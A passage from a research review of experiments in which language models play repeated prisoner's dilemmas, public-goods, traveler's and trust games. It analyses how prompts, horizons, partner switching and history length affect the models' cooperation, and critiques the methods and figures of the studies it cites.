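Pal and colleagues also tested nine short instructions, adding each one separately to the basic prompt. When told to "Try to get more points than the other agent", four models always or almost always defected, and Llama played grim trigger. With "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five defected after every outcome.

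When told to "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o never cooperated in the first round, though they had usually or always done so under the basic prompt. The instruction should have changed little, because the basic prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. GPT-5 still opened with cooperation and played something like win-stay, lose-shift, while Llama again played grim trigger.

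Constant defection is also a poor way to maximize points when the other player reciprocates. The researchers calculated how the five strategies would score against one another and against copies of themselves in games with a 1% chance of ending after each round. Llama's average points per round, summed over its five pairings, came to 9.0, compared with 7.7 for GPT-5 and 6.8 for each of the three defectors. Whether the prompt states a goal therefore matters, which makes the two early studies even harder to compare, because only Fontana and colleagues stated one in their standard prompt.

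P(C|CD) stayed at 0 for every model under all the competitive instructions, as it did under "Play like a pro". The friendly instructions had more varied effects:

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
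| "Think about fair outcomes." | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| "Be a saint." | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All five models cooperated more overall when given these instructions, and always cooperated after DD. But Llama, the only model that forgave exploitation without any instruction, forgave less with each of them. "Be a saint" lowered its P(C|CD) from 0.26 to 0.

### A known last round

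In the games with exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in round ten. Pal and colleagues also described a single-round game to the models in a prompt that ruled out further interaction. In 50 answers each, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini cooperated 8 times and Llama cooperated every time.

Claude and GPT-4o defected when the prompt said there would be no further interaction, but cooperated in round ten of ten, where the incentives are the same. The ten-round prompt gave the total length and the current round but left the models to work out that no rounds remained. It also included a record of nine rounds of mutual cooperation. Either difference could have kept the models cooperating, but the experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

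GPT-5 defected only in the last round and did not carry backward induction any further. This worked well against the other four models. It earned 32 points by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, and defecting earlier would have put cooperation in the remaining rounds at risk. In self-play, both copies defected in round ten and finished with 28 points each. A copy that defected one round earlier would have earned 30.

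Other models show a similar split. Affonso also told the models that the game would last ten rounds, and pooled results from several kinds of cooperation game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. People typically cooperate in the last round 10% to 20% of the time.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models cooperated more in public-goods games with an indefinite horizon than in those with a fixed one, but did not defect in an announced last round. Teo's explanation is that the models associate each type of game with a certain level of cooperation and do not work backward from the end. This would also fit the behavior of Claude and GPT-4o.

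Failing to defect at the end is a mistake only if the model has been told when the game ends. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models with the backward-induction solution, although the prompts never mentioned the 15-round limit. The revised version withdraws that comparison. The models' cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15, which could have been part of an equilibrium given what they knew.

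### Do the answers hold for a longer record?

Economists sometimes ask people to state in advance what they would do in every situation, a procedure called the strategy method. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites two studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the strategies people stated resembled those estimated from ordinary play. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) finds no significant difference in cooperation between the strategy method and ordinary play. But *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) reports significant differences between the two in three of six versions of the centipede game, where players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the pot grow.

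The human evidence applies only partly to these models. The models answered one prompt at a time, and each prompt presented the previous round as real, so they did not have to plan for situations that might never arise. A real match with a history length of one would present the previous round in the same way, so the answers should predict behavior in such a match well. It is less clear that they predict behavior in matches where the agent sees many rounds.

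Pal and colleagues provide some evidence on this themselves, because they also gave the models the last two rounds. If the memory-one probabilities fully described a strategy, the older round would make no difference. For GPT-4o it made very little, but the other models' answers changed a good deal:

- Claude had always cooperated after DC. With two rounds in view, it did so only if the round before that was CD, so that its own defection could pass for retaliation.
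- GPT-5 had never cooperated after CD. It now did so in 46 of 50 answers if it had exploited the other player one round earlier.
- Llama's P(C|CD) had been 0.26. It rose to 0.76 if the players had cooperated in the round before and fell to 0 if the other player had exploited Llama twice in a row.

These changes alter the accident example. The next table gives the average number of rounds until two copies both cooperate again, calculated from the measured frequencies for a pair that had cooperated for at least two rounds.

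| Two copies of | One round shown | Two rounds shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | Never |
| GPT-4o | Never | Never |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.9 | 1.2 |

Gemini's copies get stuck in mutual defection because Gemini cooperated after DD only if the round before it had been CC. Claude's copies go from taking turns defecting to a four-round cycle of DC, DD, CD, DD, which lowers their average from 2.5 points a round to 1.75. Llama's copies recover almost at once, but the same strategy can be exploited. An opponent that defects every other round would average about 3.7 points against Llama, more than the 3 from steady cooperation.

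One extra round thus changed the predicted recovery time for three of the five models, and a full record contains many more rounds. The ten-round games tested only the opening move and the response to CC, so they do not show whether the elicited strategies hold in long matches.

Elicited strategy and actual play differ most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B. The elicited strategy predicts almost certain cooperation after an opponent cooperates. In Affonso's experiments, which gave the model the full record, it cooperated after 14% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 22% of their defections. The length of the record may not explain the difference, because Affonso also pooled different games and opponents, announced the number of rounds and used a higher temperature.

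He also randomized the letters and the order of the options, while in the prompts from Pal and colleagues L always meant cooperation and came first. Some of Llama's apparent generosity could therefore be a preference for L. Llama chose L 50 times out of 50 in the single-round game, where no other player can reward cooperation later, which suggests such a preference. But a fixed preference can't explain all of its choices, because Llama chose R after every kind of defection once the prompt stated a 1% chance of ending. Repeating the questions with the labels swapped would show how much the letter affects its choices.

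The researchers sent the same prompt all 50 times, with the temperature at 0 for every model except GPT-5, so 50 identical answers are strong evidence about that wording but weak evidence about any other. Gemini's 0.42 may reflect a close call that small variations in computation tip either way. If so, two copies might not choose as independently as the recovery calculation assumes.

A more direct test would be to let two models play a real match, change one C to D in both players' records, and continue for 20 or 30 rounds. Since the models cannot tell an altered record from a true one, this would reproduce the accident exactly. Based on the elicited strategies, two copies of Claude, for example, should take turns defecting if they see one past round and follow the four-round cycle if they see two.

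## Tournaments: adapting to different opponents and partners

The elicited strategies give one frequency for each past outcome, regardless of opponent. In a tournament, a model plays many opponents, so researchers can compare how it responds to the same outcome with each of them. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments with small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares play with a fixed partner to play with a partner that changes every round.

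### Seven tournaments with selection

Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every player met every other player in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. The prompt included this probability, the goal of maximizing total score, and the record of the match, up to 20 moves. The models wrote a reason before each move, producing nearly 32,000 reasons in all.

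Between phases, strategies that scored well gained copies and weaker ones lost them. The software divided each strategy's average points per move by the average across all strategies, squared the result, multiplied it by the current number of copies and rounded to a whole number. It then adjusted the counts to keep the total at 24. A strategy with two copies therefore had to score about 12% above the average to gain a third, and about 13% below it to lose one. In one tournament with a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases. Because the rounding rule can leave the population unchanged when scores differ from the average by up to 12%, this may not be the sign of a stable balance that Payne and Alloui-Cros take it to be.

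The table gives the percentage of cases in which the two newer models cooperated after being exploited (CD) and after exploiting the other player (DC).

| Tournament | GPT-4o mini after CD | GPT-4o mini after DC | Gemini 2.5 Flash after CD | Gemini 2.5 Flash after DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 15.5 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| 25% chance of ending | 18.5 | 55.9 | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| 75% chance of ending | 16.7 | No cases | 0 | 0 |
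| 10%, random player kept in | 23.4 | 45.1 | 11.0 | 18.8 |
| 10%, three companies' models | 47.3 | 32.3 | 9.1 | 15.9 |

GPT-4o mini forgave more often than Gemini in every tournament and was quicker to stop exploiting its opponents. After mutual cooperation, both models cooperated again at least 98% of the time, except that Gemini always defected when the chance of the game ending was 75%.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the results don't show how much these figures vary between runs. The final populations are especially sensitive to chance. In the first tournament in the table, GPT-4o mini averaged 2.80 points a move and Gemini 2.79, but GPT-4o mini finished with three copies and Gemini with two. When a random player stayed in the population, Gemini finished with three copies and GPT-4o mini with two. The researchers conclude from this reversal that Gemini is the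 more flexible model, but a difference of one copy in a single run is weak evidence.

### Did the models adapt to a random player?

In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player, which cooperates half the time whatever happens, back into the population in every phase. Compared with the ordinary tournament with the same chance of ending, P(C|CD), the rate at which a model cooperates after it cooperated and its opponent defected, rose from 15.5% to 23.4% for GPT-4o mini and from 3.4% to 11.0% for Gemini. The researchers conclude that the models became more forgiving in response to a noisier environment.

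However, the prompt did not describe the population, and nothing carried over from one match to the next. Since the chance of ending was also the same in both tournaments, a given record produced the same prompt in each. Apart from random variation, the models can only have forgiven more often because they saw different records.

A larger number of random players does not explain those differences, because both tournaments contained six copies in total over the five phases, and selection removed them from the ordinary tournament only in the last phase. The rest of the population differed more. By the last phase, the ordinary tournament had seven copies of a Bayesian player, which estimates its opponent's strategy from past moves and plays the best reply. The other tournament had four, along with more copies of generous tit-for-tat and of Gradual, a strategy that offers two rounds of cooperation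 after each punishment. The models may have forgiven more because forgiving was worthwhile against more of their opponents.

Forgiving the random player itself would have been a mistake, as it was with the random opponents that Llama 2 faced, because cooperating with a random player earns an average of 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3. Forgiveness helps with noise, when a partner that usually reciprocates defects by accident.

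The tournament with three companies' models supports this reading. It began with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and the random player. GPT-4o mini's P(C|CD) was 47.3%, three times its level in the ordinary tournament, under the same rules and chance of ending. P(C|CD) in a tournament therefore depends on which opponents exploit the model as well as on the model itself.

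Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving player in this tournament. It returned to cooperation 62.6% of the time after being exploited, 64.7% after exploiting the other player and 39.7% after mutual defection. It ended with five copies, behind Gemini and the Bayesian player with six each and ahead of GPT-4o mini with three. In this one run, against mostly cooperative opponents, forgiving often did not badly hurt it. Not all Anthropic models are this forgiving. When Pal and colleagues asked the newer Claude Sonnet 4 about a single past round, it never chose to cooperate if it had been exploited in that round.

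### The stated chance of ending

With these payoffs, cooperation needs a continuation probability of 0.5. The probability was above that in the tournaments with a 10% or 25% chance of ending, and well below it in the one with a 75% chance. Gemini's overall cooperation rate followed the theory, falling from 85% to 77% and then to 2% as the chance of ending rose. GPT-4o mini's went from 88% to 87% and then up to 96%.

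The last figure overstates GPT-4o mini's generosity. When matches have a 75% chance of ending after each round, they last 1.33 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, and GPT-4o mini always opened with cooperation. It moved again after being exploited six times, and retaliated in five of them. Opening with cooperation was a mistake in matches too short to reward it, and selection had removed GPT-4o mini by the third phase.

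The written reasons suggest that both companies' models noticed the chance of ending but used it differently. In a coded sample of reasons from all seven tournaments, which includes the older models, about 95% of those from Google's models and 76% of those from OpenAI's mentioned how long the match might last. GPT-4o mini once cited the 75% chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust for later rounds. Gemini once cooperated after wrongly calculating that the match would last four rounds on average. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this error as evidence that the reasoning determined the move, and it fits that view, but it is only one case.

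### The same partner or a new one every round

In the tournaments, a model always saw a record of its own match. Tewolde and colleagues also tested records of what a partner had done to others. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3-30B. The prompts asked the models to maximize their own points and gave the actions neutral labels.

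The models played four dilemmas: the three-player public-goods game with a factor of 1.5, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game, and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a second player decides whether to share the returns.

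The researchers compared four conditions:

- The models played a single round.
- They played repeatedly with the same partner or partners and saw the last three rounds.
- They met randomly drawn partners in every round and saw those partners' last three rounds.
- They met new partners and also saw the past rounds of the players whom those partners had met.

In the repeated conditions, the models were told in the prompt that there was an 80% chance of another round. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, calculated from their average payoffs. Zero means everyone defected, and 100 means everyone cooperated.

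| Game | Single round | Same partner | New partners, their record shown | New partners, longer chain shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 77 | 41 | 36 |
| Public goods | 3 | 33 | 17 | 10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6 | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| Trust game | 9 | 89 | 67 | 43 |
| Average | 7 | 59 | 32 | 23 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game, these scores are cooperation rates that give early rounds more weight. Scores for a single round were low, with every model except GPT-4o defecting almost every time, so the models had no general tendency to cooperate. When they cooperated with a fixed partner, the prospect of further rounds must have been the reason.

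Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best. With fixed partners, the average score would rise from 59 to 99, because the models that cooperated successfully would displace the others. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, selection would instead eliminate the cooperators. The difference fits the theory, since a continuation probability of 0.8 is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile and 0.25 is not.

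### Why a record of other players' dealings helps less

Suppose Ben defects against Ana, who cooperated. If they play again, Ana knows what she did before Ben defected, and she can retaliate herself. If partners change, Ben next plays Carla, who lost nothing when he defected. He suffers for it only if Carla reads his record and chooses to punish him.

If Carla defects against Ben to punish him for exploiting Ana, and Ben cooperates in that round, her own record becomes hard to interpret. Dev, who meets her in the next round, sees that she defected against a cooperator. Ben's record showed the same thing after he exploited Ana. Dev needs Ben's record too to tell whether Carla was punishing Ben or exploiting him. He also needs Ana's record to tell whether Ben's defection was itself a justified punishment, and so on back to the first round.

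A rule called standing solves this problem in theory. Every player starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against someone in good standing. Players cooperate with those in good standing and defect against the rest. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this rule can sustain cooperation when the future matters enough, but only if players can see the complete chain of past encounters, and the models in their experiments saw only three rounds.

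With a shorter record, players could use a simpler rule: cooperate only if the record shows nothing but mutual cooperation. That rule can also be an equilibrium, but it punishes victims. Ana's record contains a round in which Ben exploited her, so her next partner defects against her too. That round goes into both their records, and defection spreads through the group. With fixed partners, a player's defection affects only its own matches.

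The models' choices suggest that they rarely excused defection that was justified punishment. When partners changed, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. This comparison is imperfect, because a partner that had just cooperated may have defected in one of the two rounds before that. Still, the pattern differs from the usual idea of reciprocity, in which helping others earns help in return.

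Scores fell in all four games when the models saw a longer chain of encounters, which suggests that missing information was not the main problem. The drop was clearest in the trust game, from 67 to 43. In the prisoner's dilemma it is not robust. Tewolde and colleagues repeated that game with other history lengths and continuation probabilities, and the longer chain gave more cooperation in two of the five settings. The models may have struggled to use a record with several layers, or the extra rounds may have shown them more defections. Uncertainty about the other players came up in 58% of the reasons the models wrote when partners changed.

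In these extra runs, cooperation showed no trend as the continuation probability rose. With the same partner, the models cooperated in 86% of prisoner's dilemma rounds at a probability of 0.7, 77% at 0.8 and 84% at 0.9. Theory does not require a trend, because all three probabilities are above the threshold of 0.5.

With new partners, cooperation fell from 54% to 41% and then to 32% as the continuation probability rose, although a higher probability should give players more incentive to cooperate. The scoring method may account for part of this. The researchers always ran 15 rounds and weighted each by the chance that the game would have reached it, so the first round counts for about 30% of the score at a probability of 0.7 but only about 13% at 0.9. If models cooperate more before anyone has a record, a lower probability raises the measured cooperation even when they play the same way.

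### Matches between people and models

Experiments with human players could test whether a model responds to the probability that the game continues when its partners also respond to it. The available studies do not test this. Jiang, Wang and Hui (2025), in *Experimental Exploration*, used games with a fixed number of rounds and varied what they told people about their partner's identity. Singh and colleagues used both a fixed length of 50 rounds and a 5% chance of ending after each round, but did not compare the two.

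Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied in detail how GPT-5.2 treats human partners. They recruited 234 people, most of whom played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against the model, which started each game with an empty record. The rest played one another. The continuation probability was 0.8 throughout. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, for which grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any continuation probability of at least 0.35.

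When the players could not chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of 98% to 100% of games, compared with 50% to 65% for the people. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these games, and the person defected first in 99.6% of the breakdowns. GPT-5.2 almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in 59% to 66% of cases it kept defecting until the game ended. People retaliated less often and for fewer rounds.

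Games lasted only five rounds on average, so many of these long punishments may have run to the end because the person never cooperated again. Anwar and Georgalos compare the punishments with GPT-4's refusal to forgive a single defection, but their own estimates suggest this milder explanation. They fitted six simple strategies to the moves, and tit-for-tat accounted for 90% of GPT-5.2's play without chat. Tit-for-tat also defects until the end if its partner does. Among the human participants, the same method assigned 40% to constant defection and another 40% to grim trigger, and neither strategy returns to cooperation after a breakdown.

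The estimates are less certain when people and the model could chat. A single chat before the first round raised joint cooperation from 45% to 81%, leaving few defections to react to. Only rounds after a defection can distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger or constant cooperation, and such rounds fell from 46.5% of the total without chat to 15.8% with the pre-game chat. The method's estimates for GPT-5.2 in games with that chat were 47% tit-for-tat and 43% grim trigger. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the change in estimates to the different histories, not to a new strategy.

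### Inference about the opponent or a reaction to its moves

An agent might work out what kind of opponent it faces and choose the best reply, or it might apply a fixed rule to the moves in the record. Both can look like adaptation. Tit-for-tat, for example, defects against a defector and cooperates with a cooperator, but it only copies the opponent's last move.

The tournament results rule out a memory-one strategy, the simplest kind of rule, for GPT-4o mini. Such a strategy would give the same P(C|CD) against every opponent, but the model's was 15.5% in one population and 47.3% in another under the same rules. Payne and Alloui-Cros don't report how many cases each figure is based on, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance alone. Earlier rounds must have affected the model's answers, as they did when Pal and colleagues showed their models two past rounds instead of one.

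However, an agent can use earlier rounds without inference. For example, it could cooperate whenever the opponent has cooperated in at least two-thirds of the rounds shown. It would then forgive a usually cooperative partner and punish one that plays randomly, without predicting what either would do next.

A better test would use opponents that cooperate equally often but react differently. The tournaments included Alternator, which switches between cooperation and defection whatever the other player does. Tit-for-tat makes the same moves when its partner alternates. An agent that only counted defections would treat the two alike, but one that looked for the cause would see that tit-for-tat was copying its moves and that cooperating steadily would restore mutual cooperation. Against Alternator, it would defect in every round. Payne and Alloui-Cros report P(C|CD) only for all opponents together,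 so it is unclear from the published figures whether the models made this distinction.

A player's four memory-one probabilities are weak evidence of how it chooses its moves. The Bayesian player, for example, is designed to infer its opponent's strategy. In the tournament with three companies' models, it cooperated 99.6% of the time after CC, 3.6% after CD, 48.0% after DC and 3.5% after DD. A grim-trigger player that makes occasional errors would produce much the same figures, except for the 48.0% after DC.

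Some of the written reasons contain explicit inference about the opponent. In one match against Alternator, Gemini described the pattern correctly and correctly predicted a defection. It then defected, but added that defecting would score more even if the prediction was wrong, so the prediction made no difference to its move. Two language models coded the sample of reasons, using different definitions of modelling the opponent. One counted only reasons that contained a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, and found modelling in 73% of them. The other also counted simple reactions, such as cooperating because the opponent had just cooperated, and found it in 85.5%.

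Singh and colleagues replaced one classic strategy with another in the middle of a game. They report that their best model took 3.7 rounds to adjust and people took 5.4. The evidence is weak, since only ten people took part, the paper does not name the models, and its introduction states that the models adapted more slowly than people. Fast adjustment would not demonstrate inference anyway, because tit-for-tat adjusts after a single round when a cooperative opponent starts defecting, while an agent that weighs the whole record needs longer to conclude that the opponent has changed.

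## How many past rounds the agent is shown

When Pal and colleagues showed five models two past rounds instead of one, four of them changed their answers considerably. Liu and colleagues extended the record to 80 rounds. In most of their comparisons, agents shown long histories cooperated less than agents shown short ones. Liu and colleagues call this effect the memory curse, and they ran five follow-up tests to find its cause.

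### Seven models, four games, nine history lengths

The researchers used seven open-weight models, all small or mid-sized by current standards. In every match, two or three copies of one model played each other. The history length was 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80, and the researchers ran each combination three times. In the prompt, they told the agent that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked it to maximize its long-run total.

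The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. The other games were the three-player public-goods game, a traveler's dilemma with prices from 2 to 5, and a trust game. A short horizon can't explain a breakdown of cooperation in the last two games either, because grim trigger can sustain cooperation with a continuation probability of only 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.625 for the player tempted to defect in the trust game.

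The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves at history lengths of 2 and 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 | 28.7 → 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 7.3 |
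| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 50.8 → 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100.0 | 45.0 → 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9 → 85.3 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 37.8 → 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88.9 → 8.0 | 98.0 → 98.3 |

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 model–game pairs, by 3 to 85 percentage points. In 11 pairs it fell by more than half. The decline depended on the game as much as on the model. Cooperation declined for six of the seven models in the trust game but for only two in the prisoner's dilemma, where the other five cooperated in at least 99.9% of rounds at every history length from 1 to 80.

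The next table gives the cooperation rate at every length for five of the pairs.

| Pair | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
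| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 63.1 | 59.8 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 34.8 |

The number of past rounds at which cooperation breaks down varies across pairs of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation drops sharply between three and five rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B cooperates almost perfectly when shown five rounds and collapses between five and twenty. Llama-3.3-70B loses half of its cooperation when it is shown two rounds instead of one. In the public-goods game, Gemma cooperates least when shown a single round.

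Some of the averages combine very different runs. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 rounds in view, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6. This means roughly one run of near-total cooperation and two with almost none.

### Problems with the reported figures

Liu and colleagues write that a match could end after any round, with 500 as the upper limit, but their software seems to have run every match to the limit. They report 378,000 pieces of reasoning, which is exactly 28 pairs times nine history lengths times three runs times 500 rounds. With a 99% chance of continuing after each round, matches would have lasted 100 rounds on average, and fewer than one in a hundred would have reached round 500. The total would then have been about 75,000.

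This doesn't change the incentives, since every prompt gave the same 99% chance of continuing. But it does make the effect of long histories look larger than it would be in a game that really ended at random. During the first 40 rounds, agents with history lengths of 40 and 80 see the same record, so any difference between them can only build up later. With a 99% chance of continuing after each round, about a third of games would end by round 40, and only about 13% would go past round 200.

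The paper also gives payoffs that weight each round by the chance of reaching it. With this weighting, the declines are smaller but still present. In the public-goods game, where payoffs translate directly into contributions, Llama-4-Scout's contributions fell from about 84% at length 2 to 64% at length 80, compared with 82.6% to 45.8% in the unweighted data. Gemma's average payoff in the trust game fell from 8.8 to 6.3, compared with 8.6 to 5.2 unweighted.

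In the traveler's dilemma, only the highest price, 5, counts as cooperation, so two sellers who both name 4 have a cooperation rate of zero even though they earn 4 points each. Qwen's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. If cooperation had broken down completely, both sellers would have earned 2.

The reported scores for the prisoner's dilemma do not match the stated payoffs. With payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, the average score should be 100 points plus one for each percentage point of cooperation. Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 54.4% of rounds at history length zero, which should give about 154 points, but the paper reports 128. The other models' scores at that length are also too low. The reported scores fit a game in which a one-sided defection earns the two players 200 points in total, not 300. If all 200 went to the defector, defecting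 against a cooperator would earn no more than cooperating, and the near-perfect cooperation of five models would be unsurprising. It is also possible that the payoffs are as stated and only the scores were miscalculated.

The five models that almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at other history lengths did so in only 2.7% to 54.4% of rounds at length zero, when they saw no history. The lack of a record cannot fully explain this, because at length one the same models cooperated in every round, including the first, when they also had no record. One possible cause is the sentence in the prompt that gives the history length. At length zero, agents read that they could see the most recent 0 rounds, which may have made the game look like a single encounter.

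### How breaches start and end

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the record for as many rounds as the agent is shown. Defections accumulate in the record and make further defection more likely.

This account does not explain the stray defection. The software did not introduce execution errors, so each first defection was a model's choice. In self-play, if a model never defects first, its record contains no defections, however long it is. The five models that cooperated steadily in the prisoner's dilemma therefore provide no evidence on whether a long record makes a model less forgiving. In the trust game, however, five of the seven models defected in about half or more of all moves, even with a record of only two rounds.

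A low cooperation rate can come from frequent breaches or from long ones. If two copies of GPT-OSS-20B cooperated for 50 rounds on average before a breach, the 92.1% cooperation rate at length 2 would mean that a breach lasted about 4 rounds, and the 20.6% rate at length 80 would mean that it lasted about 190. If every breach lasted 5 rounds instead, cooperation would last about 58 rounds at a time at length 2 and little more than one round at length 80. Longer breaches would show that the model had become less forgiving, while more frequent breaches would show that it defected more often without provocation. The paper does not report P(C|CD) or any other measure that would separate the two explanations. The large differences between runs in some pairs suggest long breaches, because short ones would average out over 500 rounds.

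A long history could slow the return to cooperation. Suppose two agents have been defecting for some time. If each is shown only the last two rounds, they no longer see any defections after cooperating for two rounds. With a history of 80 rounds, the last defection disappears only after 80 cooperative rounds, and until then each agent has a reason to doubt its partner. However, a short history doesn't start the recovery. As long as both agents defect, the last two rounds look just as bad as the last 80, and one of them has to try cooperating again.

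The models' written reasoning contains examples of this difference. With two rounds in view, Gemma switched to cooperation in round three of a trust game to break a run of defections. With 80 rounds in view, it planned in round 256 of another match to keep matching its partner's defections. GPT-OSS-20B, playing the public-goods game with 20 rounds in view, decided not to contribute again until both other players had done so together. In self-play, the other two players are copies of the same model, and if they follow the same rule, none of the three will contribute again.

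After a long record of real defections, defecting is often the best move for the next round, but never testing whether the others would return to cooperation is harder to justify. In the public-goods game, a player who contributes alone gets 0.5 points instead of the 1 point from defecting. If that contribution brings the group back to full cooperation, the player gains 0.5 points in every later round. When the game has a 99% chance of continuing after each round, 99 more rounds are expected, for a total gain of 49.5 points. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of working is at least 1 in 99. After 80 defections in a row, an agent might estimate a lower chance, but in self-play that estimate would be wrong if the partner was also waiting for a sign of cooperation.

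Against an opponent that never cooperates, a shorter record should not bring cooperation back, because the opponent defected in all the latest rounds too. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had four models from OpenAI and Google play 20 rounds against such an opponent and, from round 14 on, shortened the record they were shown. Cooperation fell from 24.9% to 20.5% when the agents kept only the last three rounds and from 25.5% to 18.4% when they kept seven. With no cut, it fell from 25.2% to 19.8%. The cuts made little difference, but half of the runs had the agents' memory switched off anyway, which would hide part of any effect.

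Llama 2 went back to cooperating with a constant defector when it was shown the full record, but not when it was shown only the last ten rounds, which is the opposite of the memory curse. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the model tends to cooperate by default and has trouble finding useful information in long prompts. A long record can therefore raise or lower cooperation, and neither effect has to come from a grudge.

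### Short and long histories in the same match

In self-play at length 80, both agents see the last 80 rounds, so each agent's behavior may be influenced by its own long record, its partner's, or both. To separate these influences, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw the last two rounds with a copy that saw the last 80. The table shows the cooperation rates in the trust game. The self-play figures for the two Llama models differ slightly from those in the main results.

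| Model | Both see 2 | Mixed match: agent that sees 2 | Mixed match: agent that sees 80 | Both see 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 38.0 | 17.7 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1 | 32.2 | 12.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.2 | 32.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 34.8 |

With every model, the agent with the longer history cooperated less, even though it had the more cooperative partner. Simple reciprocity would have made it cooperate more. The researchers call the long-history agents grudge-holders, but these agents may also have been exploiting a partner that kept cooperating. GPT-4's response to the one-time defector is ambiguous in the same way.

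Part of the gap could come from the players' roles rather than from history length. As the paper describes the trust game, the two players have different payoffs, and the short-history agent was always Player 1. Repeating the matches with the history lengths swapped would separate the two effects.

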